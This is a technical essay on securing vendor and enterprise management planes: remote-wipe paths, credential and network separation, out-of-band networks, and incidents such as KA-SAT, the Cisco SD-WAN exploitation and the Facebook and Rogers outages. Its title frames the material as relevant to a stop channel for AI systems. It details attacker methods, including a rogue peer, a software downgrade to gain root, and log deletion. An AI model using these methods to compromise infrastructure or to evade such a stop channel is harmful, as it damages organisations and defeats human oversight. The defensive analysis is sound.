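# Isolating and Hardening Vendor Management Planes Against Takeover, and What This Asks of an AI Stop Channel

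## What a vendor management plane is and how it can be taken over

A vendor management plane is the set of consoles, accounts, servers and links through which a manufacturer or service provider configures, updates, locks or wipes machines belonging to many customers. A firm that maintains the office computers of two hundred small businesses has one, as does a manufacturer that sends updates to the routers it has sold. The plane lets one technician repair ten thousand machines without visiting any of them, but an intruder who gains that technician's access can disable them all using the vendor's own functions.

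Most defences restrict who can reach a vendor management plane, from which computer, over which network and for how long. The same restrictions matter for any channel people might build to stop AI systems remotely.

### The three planes

Network engineers divide the work of a device into planes. A router's data plane carries traffic, passing each arriving packet on through another port, altering it or dropping it. Its control plane works out where packets should go, mainly by exchanging messages with neighbouring routers about which routes are open. The owner gives the router instructions through its management plane. *Management, Control and Data Planes in Network Devices and Systems* (2013), a primer for engineers, lists setting the router's interfaces, address ranges and routing protocols as work done in the management plane.

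*Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the management plane from the control plane by speed, persistence and location. The control plane sends updates within milliseconds, while management works over minutes, hours or days. Management settings also survive a restart, unlike control decisions, which are short-lived. Management has traditionally been run remotely from a central place and control on the devices themselves, although newer network designs blur this last difference. The management plane is worth attacking because it is central and its settings persist, so a change there can reach many devices and stay in force.

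A fleet of company laptops divides in much the same way. The data plane is the work employees do on them, such as handling documents, email, orders and patient records. The control plane has no exact counterpart, though a laptop's automatic choice of wireless network comes close. The management plane consists of the console where administrators set rules for the laptops, the administrators' accounts, the server that sends out commands, and the management agent, a small program on each laptop that carries out those commands.

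### The path of a wipe command

Suppose an employee leaves a laptop on a train, and the company wants to erase it. The company uses Microsoft Intune, a cloud service for managing computers and phones.

The administrator opens the Intune console in a browser, and the console redirects the browser to an identity provider, a service that checks people's identities for other systems. The identity provider asks for a password and usually a second proof of identity. If both are right, it issues a token, a short digital statement of who the person is, which service may accept it and when it expires. The identity provider signs the token with a secret key, and the console verifies the signature and lets the administrator in. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes this flow and its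 weakness. The console relies on the token instead of checking the person again. Unless the system adds further checks, anyone who copies the token can act as the administrator until it expires, and anyone who copies the signing key can create tokens in other people's names.

Many systems verify a token without contacting the identity provider again. This handles heavy traffic well but makes a stolen token hard to cancel. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore recommend that the tokens a person presents to a service last no more than an hour. A refresh token, which a program exchanges for new tokens, may last longer.

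In the console, the administrator finds the laptop in a list, selects "Wipe", chooses some options and confirms. According to Microsoft's instructions, the account needs only the Help Desk Operator role or a custom role that includes the wipe permission. A second administrator has to approve the command only if the company has set a policy requiring it.

The laptop may be switched off, so the command has to wait somewhere. Omnissa, which makes a competing management product, documents the usual solution for Apple devices. Its server adds an entry to a command queue in its database and has Apple's notification service alert the device. When the device connects, it collects every waiting command. In Microsoft's design for Windows laptops, the management server authenticates to a notification service with a stored secret, then sends a notification that carries no command and only prompts the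 laptop to check in. The service can hold the notification for an offline laptop, and laptops also check in on their own schedule.

When the laptop calls in, its agent opens an encrypted connection, and the laptop and server prove their identities to each other. After that, "The DM server is in control", as Microsoft's *OMA DM protocol support* puts it (DM stands for device management). The server sends commands, and the agent executes them and returns the results. A wipe is one of these commands, addressed to an item named doWipe in the laptop's tree of settings.

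How persistent a wipe is depends on the command. A user can defeat the ordinary Windows wipe by turning the power off and on. Microsoft also offers a protected version that retries until the reset is complete, but it may leave some machines unable to start. Apple's *Erase Device* command takes effect at once, even on a locked device, and gives the user no warning, but the device does not retry if the first attempt fails.

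Finally, the laptop returns a status code, which the console logs. For a Windows wipe, that code shows only that the laptop accepted the command, not that it finished the wipe. *Understanding Windows Remote Wipe Failures in Microsoft Intune*, a post on a blog for administrators, describes laptops that just restarted and went back to the login screen, while Intune listed the wipe as successful and dropped them from its records.

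### Why devices obey, and why one account reaches so many

The laptop checks that it has reached the right server, but not who ordered the wipe, whether that person had a reason, or whether five thousand other laptops received the same order in the past minute. Apple's sample erase request contains the type of command, two settings and an identifying number, but no information about an administrator. The identity provider and the console do all the checks on the person before the command is sent, so an intruder who gets past both can send commands that the laptop cannot distinguish from genuine ones.

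There is a good reason for this. If a stolen laptop asked for confirmation at the keyboard, the thief could refuse. Urgent security updates also have to reach machines whose users are asleep or would rather put them off.

The same design lets a single account reach every enrolled machine, because the machines all trust one server and that server accepts commands from any account with the right role. Microsoft also lets other programs send the wipe command, so a short script can repeat it for each machine in the list. *Software Deployment Tools*, an entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists among the possible results of such access running an intruder's code on all connected systems and wiping every hard drive. The one natural limit is that a laptop must be on and connected to receive the command, as Microsoft notes. Machines that are off at the time are wiped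 when they reconnect, unless someone has cancelled the command by then.

### A vendor's plane and a customer's tenant

A cloud management service has two management planes, one inside the other. The inner plane is the tenant, a walled-off portion of the service that each customer gets, with its own administrators, devices and rules. The outer plane belongs to the provider and consists of the staff, servers and signing keys that run the service for every customer. An intruder in a tenant can reach that customer's machines, while an intruder in the provider's plane may be able to reach every customer's. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that the attackers who wiped devices at the medical technology firm Stryker in March 2026 did so from Stryker's own Intune console, which would make the attack a takeover of a tenant, not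 of Microsoft's plane.

The division also determines who can fix what. In Galluzzo and Regenscheid's example of software run as a cloud service, the provider issues and signs the tokens and secures the infrastructure, while the customer decides who may do what and sets up the sign-in checks. A customer can meet all its responsibilities and still be harmed by a fault on the provider's side. In one case they describe, foreign attackers stole a signing key that should have worked only in a provider's commercial service. Because of a fault in how other systems validated tokens, the key also opened government mailboxes, and the attackers took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency. The draft proposes restricting each key to the smallest practical group, such as a single tenant, so that a stolen key gives no access beyond that group.

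Firms that administer other firms' computers fall between the two cases. Such a firm may hold an administrator account in each client's tenant without owning any of the underlying cloud service. Its staff accounts then amount to a vendor management plane, and an intruder who takes them over can move from client to client.

### Five points of entry

An intruder can get in at five places along the path of the wipe command. The most direct is the administrator's identity. An intruder can buy a leaked password, talk a help desk into resetting one, or lure the administrator to a false sign-in page. Phishing-resistant sign-in prevents the last of these, but codes typed in from a phone do not, because the false page can pass the code to the real one within seconds. NIST defines phishing resistance as a sign-in protocol's ability to keep secrets and valid codes from an impostor "without relying on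 the vigilance of the claimant", and recognises two ways of achieving it. The first, used by security keys built to the FIDO2 standard, selects the secret according to the site's verified domain name, so a false site obtains nothing that works on the real one. The second, used by the smart cards that US government staff carry, signs details of the particular encrypted connection, so the signature does not work on any other.

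Least privilege, the principle that an account should hold only the powers its owner's job requires, limits what an intruder gains if sign-in protections fail. Microsoft (2026) divides this into limits on the actions an administrator can take and limits on the users and devices those actions can affect. A technician in Lyon might be able to wipe only the Lyon office's laptops, so someone who stole that account could not wipe the rest of the company's fleet. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, extends the advice to management products other than Intune. Least privilege can't eliminate every powerful account, because somebody has to be able to assign the roles. Even a well-run tenant has Microsoft's broadest roles, Global Administrator and Intune Administrator, and the best a company can do is give them to few people and not use them for daily work.

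The administrator's computer is the second point of entry, and a strong sign-in does little to protect it. An intruder who controls the machine can wait for the administrator to sign in, then copy the token or send commands through the open browser. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, describes a set-up in which people administer Intune from an ordinary work laptop with forty browser tabs open and extensions of doubtful origin. The administrator role in that set-up is permanent, so a stolen token gives the intruder full administrator powers at any hour. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest tying tokens to a key that stays on the device. This makes a copied token useless elsewhere but does not stop someone working on the infected machine.

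Third, the console is software and can have faults of its own. A fault in its sign-in page, or in the code that accepts commands, may let an intruder issue commands without an account, however secure the administrators' sign-in is. Routers have a similar weakness. CISA's *Securing Network Infrastructure Devices* points out that manufacturers ship them with exploitable services switched on for ease of installation, and that owners often neglect to patch them. An intruder can also tamper with software before the customer receives it. Attackers did this in the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in December 2020, and their malicious code reached thousands of organisations through a supplier they trusted.

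Stored keys and service credentials are the fourth. Programs often sign in to other programs with nobody at the keyboard to touch a security key, as the management server did with its secret for the notification service. Whoever copies such a secret can often use it from anywhere. NIST adds that API keys, the fixed secrets that many programs present, are notorious for granting too much access. How much harm a thief can do depends on the secret. A thief with only the notification secret could prompt laptops to call in, but the laptops would still take their commands from the real server. A stolen signing key is far more dangerous. The SolarWinds attackers used their access to signing certificates to forge signed statements of identity, which let them bypass multifactor authentication.

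The fifth point is the network path between administrator, console and device. Some older management protocols send passwords unencrypted, which an intruder listening to the traffic can collect. DISA's *Network Management Security Guidance At-a-Glance* (2017), written for the US Department of Defense, also describes in-band management, in which instructions to a router use the same links and interfaces as ordinary traffic. Without filters, an infected office computer on such a network may be able to reach the router's sign-in prompt. The laptop in the wipe example has an encrypted session, which makes commands difficult to forge. But encryption does not guarantee delivery, and an intruder who controls the company's gateway router can block the command so that the laptop is not wiped.

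Each of the five main protections addresses only some of these points. The console's own software is the least protected, because separation reduces the number of people who can reach a faulty console but doesn't remove the fault, which requires a patch.

| Protection | How it works | Point of entry it should close |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of planes | Consoles and management ports accept connections only from designated management systems | Network path; in part, the console's software |
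| Out-of-band network | Management traffic has a path that does not depend on the managed network | Network path |
| Privileged access workstation | Administrators work from a locked-down computer with no email or general web browsing | Administrator's computer |
| Just-in-time rights, with second-person approval | An account receives its powers on request for a short, recorded period, and sensitive commands wait for another authorised person | Administrator's identity |
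| Zero-trust design | Systems check each request against identity, device and policy, wherever it comes from | Administrator's identity; network path; in part, stored keys |

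## Separating the management plane from the data plane

A management plane is separate from the data plane when nothing in the data plane can reach a management interface (network separation) and no data-plane credential works on one (credential separation). With both in place, an infected computer in the accounts office can't open the firewall console's sign-in page, and the accountant's password wouldn't work on that page even if the computer could open it.

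A company can isolate its management network without separating its administrator accounts, or do the reverse. If its firewall console is on a closed network but administrators sign in with their email passwords, an intruder who steals one of those passwords needs only a way onto that network. If administrators have separate accounts but every computer in the building can open the console, a flaw in the sign-in page may let an intruder in without an account.

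Here, "management interface" means only the administrator side of a management server, which accepts new commands. Managed machines still have to reach the device side, where the laptop in the wipe example collected its commands. Separation keeps the data plane away from the administrator side, and it also has to stop anyone who connects on the device side from getting through to it.

### Grades of separation

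The cheapest way to keep two networks apart is a virtual network, or VLAN. Office computers and management ports share the same switches and cables, but the switch labels each group's traffic and keeps it within the group. Traffic can still pass between groups through a router, so the separation depends on the router's access control lists, which set which addresses may exchange traffic. DISA requires such a list on every interface that routes traffic, including those that exist only in software, because one interface without a list leaves a path open. An intruder who takes over the switch can also move a port from one group to the other.

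A separate routing table isolates management traffic at the router instead of the switch. The router keeps one table for management and another for everything else, and neither contains routes to the other's addresses. This separation fails if someone sets the router to copy routes between the tables, which DISA warns against, or if an intruder takes over the router and so controls both tables.

An encrypted tunnel carries management traffic across a shared network without letting other users read or alter it. CISA notes that a tunnel may be the only workable option for remote sites. The tunnel's weak points are the gateways at each end, which control access. One wrong setting there can let an outsider into the management network even when the encryption works perfectly.

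Physical separation gives management traffic its own switches and cables, which connect to a dedicated port on each device. A true management port never forwards passing traffic, so someone in the data plane cannot send packets through it. CISA considers physical separation the most secure option, though expensive to build and maintain. Any machine connected to both networks can undo the separation, including every managed device. An intruder who takes over one router through its data plane can try to reach the others through its management port, unless the management network blocks traffic between devices.

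None of this provides credential separation. For that, the console needs its own accounts and preferably its own directory (the database in which an organisation keeps its accounts and groups). If the console takes its list of administrators from the office directory, an intruder who controls that directory can add themselves to the list. A second directory prevents this as long as it does not trust the first. Administrators can still undo the separation by using the same password in both directories or by having password resets sent to their office mailboxes. Separate accounts also do not protect against a fault that lets an intruder skip the sign-in.

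### What US agencies must do

On 13 June 2023 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 23-02, an order to civilian federal agencies. Intruders had been using badly configured network devices to get into whole organisations. *BOD 23-02* applies to devices whose management interfaces are reachable over the public internet. It covers routers, switches, firewalls, proxies, load balancers, the VPN devices that give remote staff access to an internal network, and the controllers built into servers for remote operation.

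An agency has 14 days to act once it discovers such an interface or hears of it from CISA. It may either remove the interface from the internet, so that only an internal network can reach it, or leave it reachable behind a policy enforcement point, a system that checks each request before letting it through (described in "Zero-trust design for administration"). CISA prefers the enforcement point and wants it on a separate system. According to the implementation guidance for CISA's *BOD 23-02*, a separate check still protects the device if its management interface is faulty or compromised.

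Taking a management interface off the internet falls well short of separating it from the data plane. CISA's directive forbids the worst exposure, in which anyone in the world can try the sign-in page. But CISA accepts a VLAN, a firewall or a private address as removal, and one layout it approves leaves management interfaces open to the whole internal network, where an infected office computer could reach all of them. CISA recommends an isolated management network but does not require one, and the directive does not require administrators to have separate accounts.

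That exposure was not rare. Later the same month, Censys (2023), a company that maps machines visible from the internet, examined more than 50 federal agencies and sub-agencies. It found nearly 250 exposed web interfaces for network appliances, including firewalls and routers, among over 13,000 machines. It also found several console servers exposed to the internet, even though this hardware is meant to give administrators a separate way to reach equipment.

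Little public evidence shows how far agencies have closed these gaps. In its review of its work in 2023, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA’s 2023 Year in Review highlights efforts to safeguard critical infrastructure*, CISA credits the directive with fixing hundreds of exposed interfaces. That figure does not show what share remained exposed, which also depends on how many were found and how many appeared later. CISA must report on compliance every year to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the White House budget office, but the directive does not require it to publish the reports.

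### The KA-SAT attack

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. The modems connected homes to the internet through the KA-SAT satellite. The American company Viasat had bought the satellite and its ground equipment the year before, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, still ran the ground network for Viasat.

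Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* says the attacker exploited a misconfigured VPN appliance to enter what Viasat calls the "trusted management segment" of the network, then moved to the segment staff used to operate the network. From there the attacker sent what Viasat calls "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory, leaving them unable to join the network. Viasat found no sign that the attacker had tampered with the modems' software or used the normal update process.

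Shortly after 03:00 UTC, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. As network staff forced the offending modems off, new ones took over for several hours. The flood came through the data plane, so separating the management plane from it would not have stopped the flood. During the flood, the number of connected modems was also slowly falling. At about 04:15 the fall became steep, and over the next 45 minutes modems across much of Europe dropped off and did not try to reconnect.

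Viasat says only that "tens of thousands" of modems were lost, including most of those that had been active in Ukraine. When it published its account, it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to distributors. A factory reset would restore the damaged modems, and over-the-air updates got some working again. Viasat decided that replacing the rest was most efficient.

KA-SAT already had a separate management segment, but the boundary around it failed and there was no effective barrier inside. A correctly configured VPN appliance would have closed this route. A second barrier might also have closed it by forcing the attacker to break in twice. For example, the segment that commanded the modems could have used its own accounts and accepted connections only from a few named machines. Whether this would have worked is uncertain, because Viasat did not explain what was wrong with the appliance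 or which credentials the attacker used along the way. The account of how the attacker got in also rests largely on Viasat's word. According to Aerospace America, two outside investigations also identified the VPN appliance as the entry point, but one relied on public sources and the other on a single attacked modem, so neither examined the appliance directly.

The Viasat attack affected only one consumer section of the network. Government and mobility customers that Viasat managed directly kept their service, even though they used the same satellite. Dividing a management plane by customer group can confine an attack in this way, but the attacker may not have tried to go further.

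### When the boundary has a fault: Cisco SD-WAN

A correct setting would have kept the KA-SAT attacker out, but Cisco's Catalyst SD-WAN itself had no setting that users could have corrected to keep an attacker out. A software-defined wide area network (SD-WAN) joins an organisation's offices over ordinary internet lines, with a few central machines directing the routers at each site. In Cisco's version, the Manager is the administrators' console and the Controller passes routes and policies to the routers. These machines are supposed to authenticate one another before they connect as peers.

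In February 2026 Cisco disclosed that this check did not work properly (CVE-2026-20127). Someone with no account could send crafted requests to log in to the Controller as a powerful internal user. They could then reach NETCONF, a protocol for changing network settings, and alter the configuration of the whole SD-WAN.

NSA's *Exploitation of Cisco SD-WAN appliances* (2026), a joint notice with CISA and agencies in four other countries, warns that intruders were targeting organisations worldwide. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Cisco SD-WAN Threat Hunt Guide* (2026) describes their method. The intruder added a rogue peer, a machine of their own that the system mistook for one of its components. The system gave this peer an address in VPN 512, the restricted network that Cisco sets aside for management, so having a separate management network did not keep the intruder out.

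The internal account had only limited power over the Controller. To gain unrestricted (root) access, the intruder used the built-in update function to install an older version of the software with a publicly known fault, exploited the fault, and then restored the original version. They created accounts that resembled existing ones, deleted logs, and switched off a network interface that the machines used to send log entries to an outside server.

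Cisco Talos, the company's threat research group, found evidence of the activity going back to 2023, but investigators did not identify the fault until late 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* gives its severity score as 10, the top of the scale. Once the fault was public, CISA issued Emergency Directive 26-03 on 25 February 2026, which gave agencies until the end of the next day to list their affected systems and until 5 p.m. on 27 February to install the updates, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). In March, CISA (2026) required further work, including a report on the steps agencies had taken to send it their logs.

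Separate credentials were no defence, because the intruder needed no credential. Network separation gave some protection when something outside the product enforced it. Cisco stated that the fault affected the Controller and Manager in every configuration, whether in customers' own data centres or hosted by Cisco, and that no workaround existed. For customers who could not update at once, it recommended firewall rules that accept connections to the remote login and NETCONF ports only from known addresses. Cisco had tested these rules successfully but offered them only as a temporary measure. The firewall remained useful because it did not share the faulty code. CISA had used the same reasoning in 2023 when it asked for an enforcement point separate from the device.

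A firewall can't completely close off a system like this, because the Controller has to accept connections from branch-office routers over the internet. The fault in the peering check let an outsider get from this exposed device side to the administrator side. Cisco later disclosed another authentication bypass, CVE-2026-20182, in the same two products. It also had no workaround, and Cisco Talos linked the attacks exploiting it to the same group.

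The Australian Cyber Security Centre reports that investigators saw no movement from the SD-WAN into the rest of any victim's network. The boundary between the two may have held, or the intruder may have had no interest in crossing it, or may have crossed it and erased the evidence. In any case, someone who can reconfigure an organisation's SD-WAN can cut off its offices without leaving the management plane.

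### The hypervisor console

A different problem arises when the management plane controls the boundary that is supposed to protect it. A hypervisor is software that runs many virtual machines on one physical server and links them through virtual switches. From its console, an administrator can create, copy, move and delete the virtual machines, and decide which network each one joins.

Suppose a company runs its office servers and its firewall as virtual machines on the same hardware, and uses a VLAN to keep the office servers away from the hypervisor console. The console configures the virtual switches that enforce the VLAN, so an intruder who reaches it can attach an infected office server to the management network in a few clicks. The intruder can also switch off the firewall. The segmentation helps keep intruders out of the console, but it cannot contain one who gets in.

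Credential separation can fail in the same way. If a company's second directory, set up for its administrators, is a virtual machine on the same hardware, an intruder at the console can copy its disk and search the copy for passwords and keys without signing in to the directory. Copying a running machine is a routine function, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that investigators capture the disk and memory of a virtual SD-WAN appliance by taking a snapshot at the hypervisor. An intruder could take the same snapshot. When a company runs its SD-WAN Controller on a hypervisor, the hypervisor is therefore a second management plane above the first, and it needs at least as much protection.

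The solution is to build the boundary from something the console can't change. A physical firewall with its own administrators can stand in front of the console, and the console's accounts can be in a directory that runs on other hardware. But the firewall has a management interface too, and someone who takes over that interface can allow access to the console. This chain of management interfaces has to end somewhere, and the simplest place is a port that works only for a person standing next to the machine. CISA's directive similarly does not normally cover a serial port (a socket for a direct cable) unless a console server makes the port reachable over a network.

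This arrangement costs money and slows repairs. Separate hardware for the directory may be excessive for a small company with two servers. The case for a boundary outside the management console's control is much stronger for a service provider whose hypervisors run many customers' systems, because one console can delete all of those systems.

### Consoles that are on the internet by design

An obvious objection is that much of this is out of date. Cloud consoles such as Microsoft's Intune are on the public internet so that administrators can use them from anywhere, and the customer has no management port to unplug or cable to reroute. If network separation is impossible for consoles that control whole fleets of laptops, it seems to apply only to routers and server rooms. BOD 23-02 seems to support this objection, since it excludes the portals and programming interfaces through which customers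 manage cloud services. CISA covered cloud services in a separate directive, BOD 25-01, in December 2024.

A customer can't put a firewall between the internet and Microsoft's sign-in page, but it can separate credentials in the cloud as well as anywhere else. A company can create administrator accounts that exist only in the cloud service, have no mailbox and do not depend on the office directory. Then neither a stolen office password nor control of the office directory gives an attacker access to the console. The company can also have the identity provider refuse administrators who are not using a designated computer, which restores some of the protection of a closed network. Similarly, CISA's preferred remedy for routers lets an interface stay reachable from the internet if a separate system checks every request.

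The customer does lose the independence of that check. An agency can buy a router from one company and the system that guards it from another, so a fault in the router leaves that system in place. With a cloud console, the provider usually runs the sign-in, the check and the console, so a single fault, like the one that allowed a stolen signing key to open government mailboxes, can let an intruder past all three.

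The provider has more freedom in its own plane. Customers need to reach the console from the internet, but not the systems staff use to run the service or the machines that hold its signing keys. The provider can therefore fully separate both the networks and the credentials for those systems and machines.

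## Out-of-band management networks

An out-of-band network carries management traffic on a path that does not depend on the network it manages. It should still work when production, the network that does an organisation's ordinary work, is down, congested or controlled by an intruder. A separate management network keeps intruders away from management consoles, but it can still fail at the same time as production. For example, if a company gives management traffic its own VLAN and the switch carrying that VLAN crashes, administrators lose access just when they need it.

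Official guidance uses the term "out-of-band" more loosely. NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) applies it to any alternate path that isolates management traffic, including a tunnel over the same cables as production. DISA likewise allows encrypted tunnels between sites that have no dedicated links. These tunnels keep management traffic separate from production traffic, but one cut cable still stops both. For organisations that manage their routers in-band, DISA recommends giving management traffic priority so that staff can still work during congestion. This does not help if a router has crashed or an intruder who controls it discards the management traffic.

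### The parts, from administrator to crashed router

Suppose a bad configuration has cut off a router in an unstaffed building. An administrator in another city first signs in to a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only entrance to the management network and records what each person does there. From the jump host, the administrator connects to a console server in the building, a box whose serial ports are each wired to the console port of one device. The serial connection doesn't use the router's network settings, so it works even when those settings are wrong. The administrator can then restore the old configuration without sending anyone to the site.

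Another reason NSA recommends serial connections for critical devices is that a serial cable carries a text session and no network packets, which NSA calls a protocol break. An intruder who has taken over a firewall therefore can't use the cable to connect to other devices on the management network.

Servers have a more powerful equivalent, the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer inside the server with its own firmware. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* notes that administrators can reach the BMC over the network even when the server is switched off. They can use it to turn the server on or off, use its screen and keyboard remotely, update its firmware and install an operating system.

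The links between sites are the expensive part of an out-of-band network. Cisco's *Out of band best practices*, last updated in November 2025, recommends two management routers at every site, each with at least two physically separate connections to other sites. No two network circuits should share a point of failure, and management traffic should never cross the devices it controls. Each router, switch and console server needs two power supplies on different power circuits. Where practical, Cisco also advises against running critical links through the same patch panel, since one careless technician could unplug both. To save money, it suggests reusing old production equipment that still has a support contract.

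For mobile phone masts without a second fibre route, Cisco suggests 4G or 5G as a further path for management traffic, using either the operator's own network or another company's. Only another company's network protects against a failure of the operator's whole network.

Administrators also have to be able to sign in during an outage. If the jump host checks passwords against the office directory and the outage cuts off that directory, nobody may be able to use the management network even though it still works. Cisco therefore prefers dedicated sign-in and logging services for the management network. It also wants devices to fall back to a local account if they can't reach the multifactor service. But an intruder who can block that service may then need only a password, so these break-glass accounts need their own controls.

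### Physical and virtual designs

An out-of-band network can have its own equipment (a physical design) or share the production network's equipment through VLANs, separate routing tables or tunnels (a virtual design). Like CISA, NSA prefers the physical design, but it accepts the cheaper virtual one after a detailed risk assessment. NSA's main concern with virtual designs is that production machines could capture management traffic or that this traffic could stray onto the production network, and its main remedy is strong encryption. NSA compares the designs on security and cost, but a virtual network also goes down when the shared equipment fails, and encryption doesn't prevent that.

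Government advice became stricter after a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon broke into major telecoms companies to spy on their traffic. In December 2024, CISA and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*. The agencies had seen the hackers exploit existing weaknesses but use no new techniques. They told operators to build a physically separate out-of-band network and to accept management connections only from that network.

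| | NSA, 2020 | CISA and partners, 2024 | Cisco, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Physical preferred; virtual acceptable after a risk assessment | Physical | Dedicated routers, switches and circuits |
| Everyday route to a device | Management network only | Out-of-band network only | Production network first, management port second, console port third |
| Sign-in | No authentication server shared with production in a virtual design | Central server with no link to the main corporate identity store | Central directory for remote access; local account if the multifactor service is unreachable |
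| If an intruder takes over one device | Serial connections keep critical devices from reaching others | No management connections between devices | Access lists block unauthorised connections between devices |

The sharpest disagreement is over which network administrators should use day to day. In Cisco's arrangement, they normally reach devices through the production network and use the out-of-band network when that fails. The management interfaces must therefore accept connections from production, which gives up much of the benefit of separation. The backup path also sits idle most of the time, so a broken link or an expired password may go unnoticed until an emergency. To catch such faults, Cisco recommends checking the ports regularly and running a full failover test at least once a year.

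Under the agencies' arrangement, administrators use the out-of-band path for all their work, so they soon notice if it breaks. But while the path is down, they can't manage the production network, even if that network is healthy. For a telecoms operator worried about intruders, this arrangement is usually the better choice, because the production network can run for a few hours without new instructions.

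NSA's and Cisco's advice also conflicts on sign-in. NSA warns that an authentication server serving both networks gives intruders a way to move between them. Cisco recommends connecting remote access to a central directory such as Microsoft's Active Directory, and a company that used its office directory for this would create that risk. A second directory inside the management network would satisfy both recommendations. Cisco also contributed to the 2024 guidance, so the difference probably reflects the purpose of each document. The agencies were trying to keep spies out, while Cisco was mainly concerned with reaching broken equipment.

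For its most critical sites, Cisco adds a third path, an SD-WAN with a mobile connection and controllers in a public cloud. This path could survive the loss of both the production network and the ordinary management network, but it also puts more management software within reach of the internet. A company that used Catalyst SD-WAN for this emergency path would have exposed it to the authentication flaw that intruders exploited from 2023.

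### Facebook, October 2021

Many organisations have no management path that works in an emergency. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most CIOs and CISOs expect to contain attacks*, reports that few organisations can reach their critical infrastructure right away when the primary network fails. Facebook had an out-of-band network, but it failed along with the production network.

On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's whole backbone, the private network that joins its data centres. The command was meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity. An auditing tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug. Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* reproduces much of the company's explanation.

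The failure then spread to Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses. These servers stop advertising their addresses to the internet if they lose contact with the data centres, because that suggests their own connection is faulty. When the backbone went down, they all stopped advertising at the same time. The servers were still running, but no one could find them, and many of the internal tools engineers would have used for repairs also stopped working.

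Data Center Frontier reports that Facebook's outage lasted more than five hours. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* puts it at six hours and says it affected some 3 billion users, but notes that the user figure relies on Facebook's marketing.

Facebook wrote that its "primary and out-of-band network access was down", but did not say why the out-of-band access had failed. On a network engineers' mailing list the next day, Metz (2021), in *FB Outage AAR I*, guessed that staff did not have the out-of-band equipment's network addresses and were relying on DNS to look them up. If he was right, the equipment may have been working all along, and a printed list of addresses would have let staff reach it. The cause could also have been something else that the two networks shared.

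Technicians had to go to the data centres and repair the systems by hand. Facebook said it took extra time to activate the secure access procedures for getting people on site and working on the servers. *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, cites news reports that engineers could not get into the buildings and that employees were locked out of internal communication tools. After technicians regained control, they could not switch everything back on at once, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden rise could have damaged electrical systems.

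### Rogers, July 2022

The evidence on the Canadian telecoms company Rogers is better because the regulator commissioned an outside review. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) states plainly that the management network depended on the network that failed, though the review relies mainly on the company's own answers and its published version has many redactions.

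At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, Rogers staff deleted a filter from a router while upgrading the core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. The filter had limited how many routes the router passed on. Without it, the core routers received more routing data than they could handle. They had no overload protection, and by 4:58 they had crashed. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call 911. Rogers gradually restored service by 7 a.m. the next day, about 26 hours after the crash.

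Remote staff could not get into the management network because it ran over the core. The network operations centre had no backup connection from another company, so Rogers had to send people to the routers. Most staff used Rogers phones and home internet, so they had trouble contacting one another. About five hours into the outage, Rogers was sending SIM cards from rival operators to its remote sites. The chief technology officer had warned two of those rivals about possible cyberattacks an hour after the crash.

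Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause of the outage. Engineers could not at first see the failed routers' error logs, and they focused on the core routers when the fault was in the configuration of others. Better remote access would have shown them the logs sooner, but staff would still have had to work out which of that night's several changes to reverse. Xona Partners concluded that the lack of independent access prolonged the outage but did not estimate by how much.

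A mobile phone can make an emergency call on a rival network if it finds no signal from its own. Rogers's radio masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed with Rogers, whose core network could not connect the call. Automatic failover to an out-of-band path can fail in the same way if it only checks whether the nearest equipment is switched on.

Rogers later built a management network with its own core and bought connections from other companies for the console equipment at some of its sites. It also gave its incident teams backup SIM cards. Rogers confirmed that it had carried out all the measures, according to a July 2024 letter from the Canadian regulator, CRTC's *Telecom* (2024).

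### The cost of a shared dependency

A simple calculation shows why a hidden link between the two networks matters so much. Suppose production is down 0.1% of the time and the out-of-band path is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of finding both down is the product of the two:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 0.001% of the time.

Now suppose that both networks also need the same DNS service, which fails 0.05% of the time. Whenever it fails, both networks are down. During the remaining 99.95% of the time, they are down together only by coincidence. The total is therefore:

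0.0005 + (0.9995 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.00051, or about 0.051% of the time.

That is about fifty times worse. Nearly all of it comes from the shared service, so a more reliable out-of-band path barely helps. The last row of this table shows the case where the company makes the path ten times more reliable but keeps the DNS dependency.

| Arrangement | Both networks down | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001% | about 5 minutes |
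| Shared DNS service | 0.051% | about 4.5 hours |
| Shared DNS service, out-of-band path down only 0.1% of the time | 0.050% | about 4.4 hours |

The calculation treats the 0.1% and 1% as each network's own faults and adds DNS failures separately. If those figures already include DNS failures, the total barely changes, but the out-of-band path is also down in about half of all production outages, compared with one in a hundred if the networks were independent.

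Such dependencies are hard to find on paper. Rogers held emergency drills before 2022, but they revealed neither the missing backup connections nor the staff's reliance on the company's own phones. Xona Partners recommended going beyond "tabletop drills", in which people talk through an imaginary failure. A more demanding test is to cut a site off from the production network and see whether administrators can still find the equipment, sign in and make a change.

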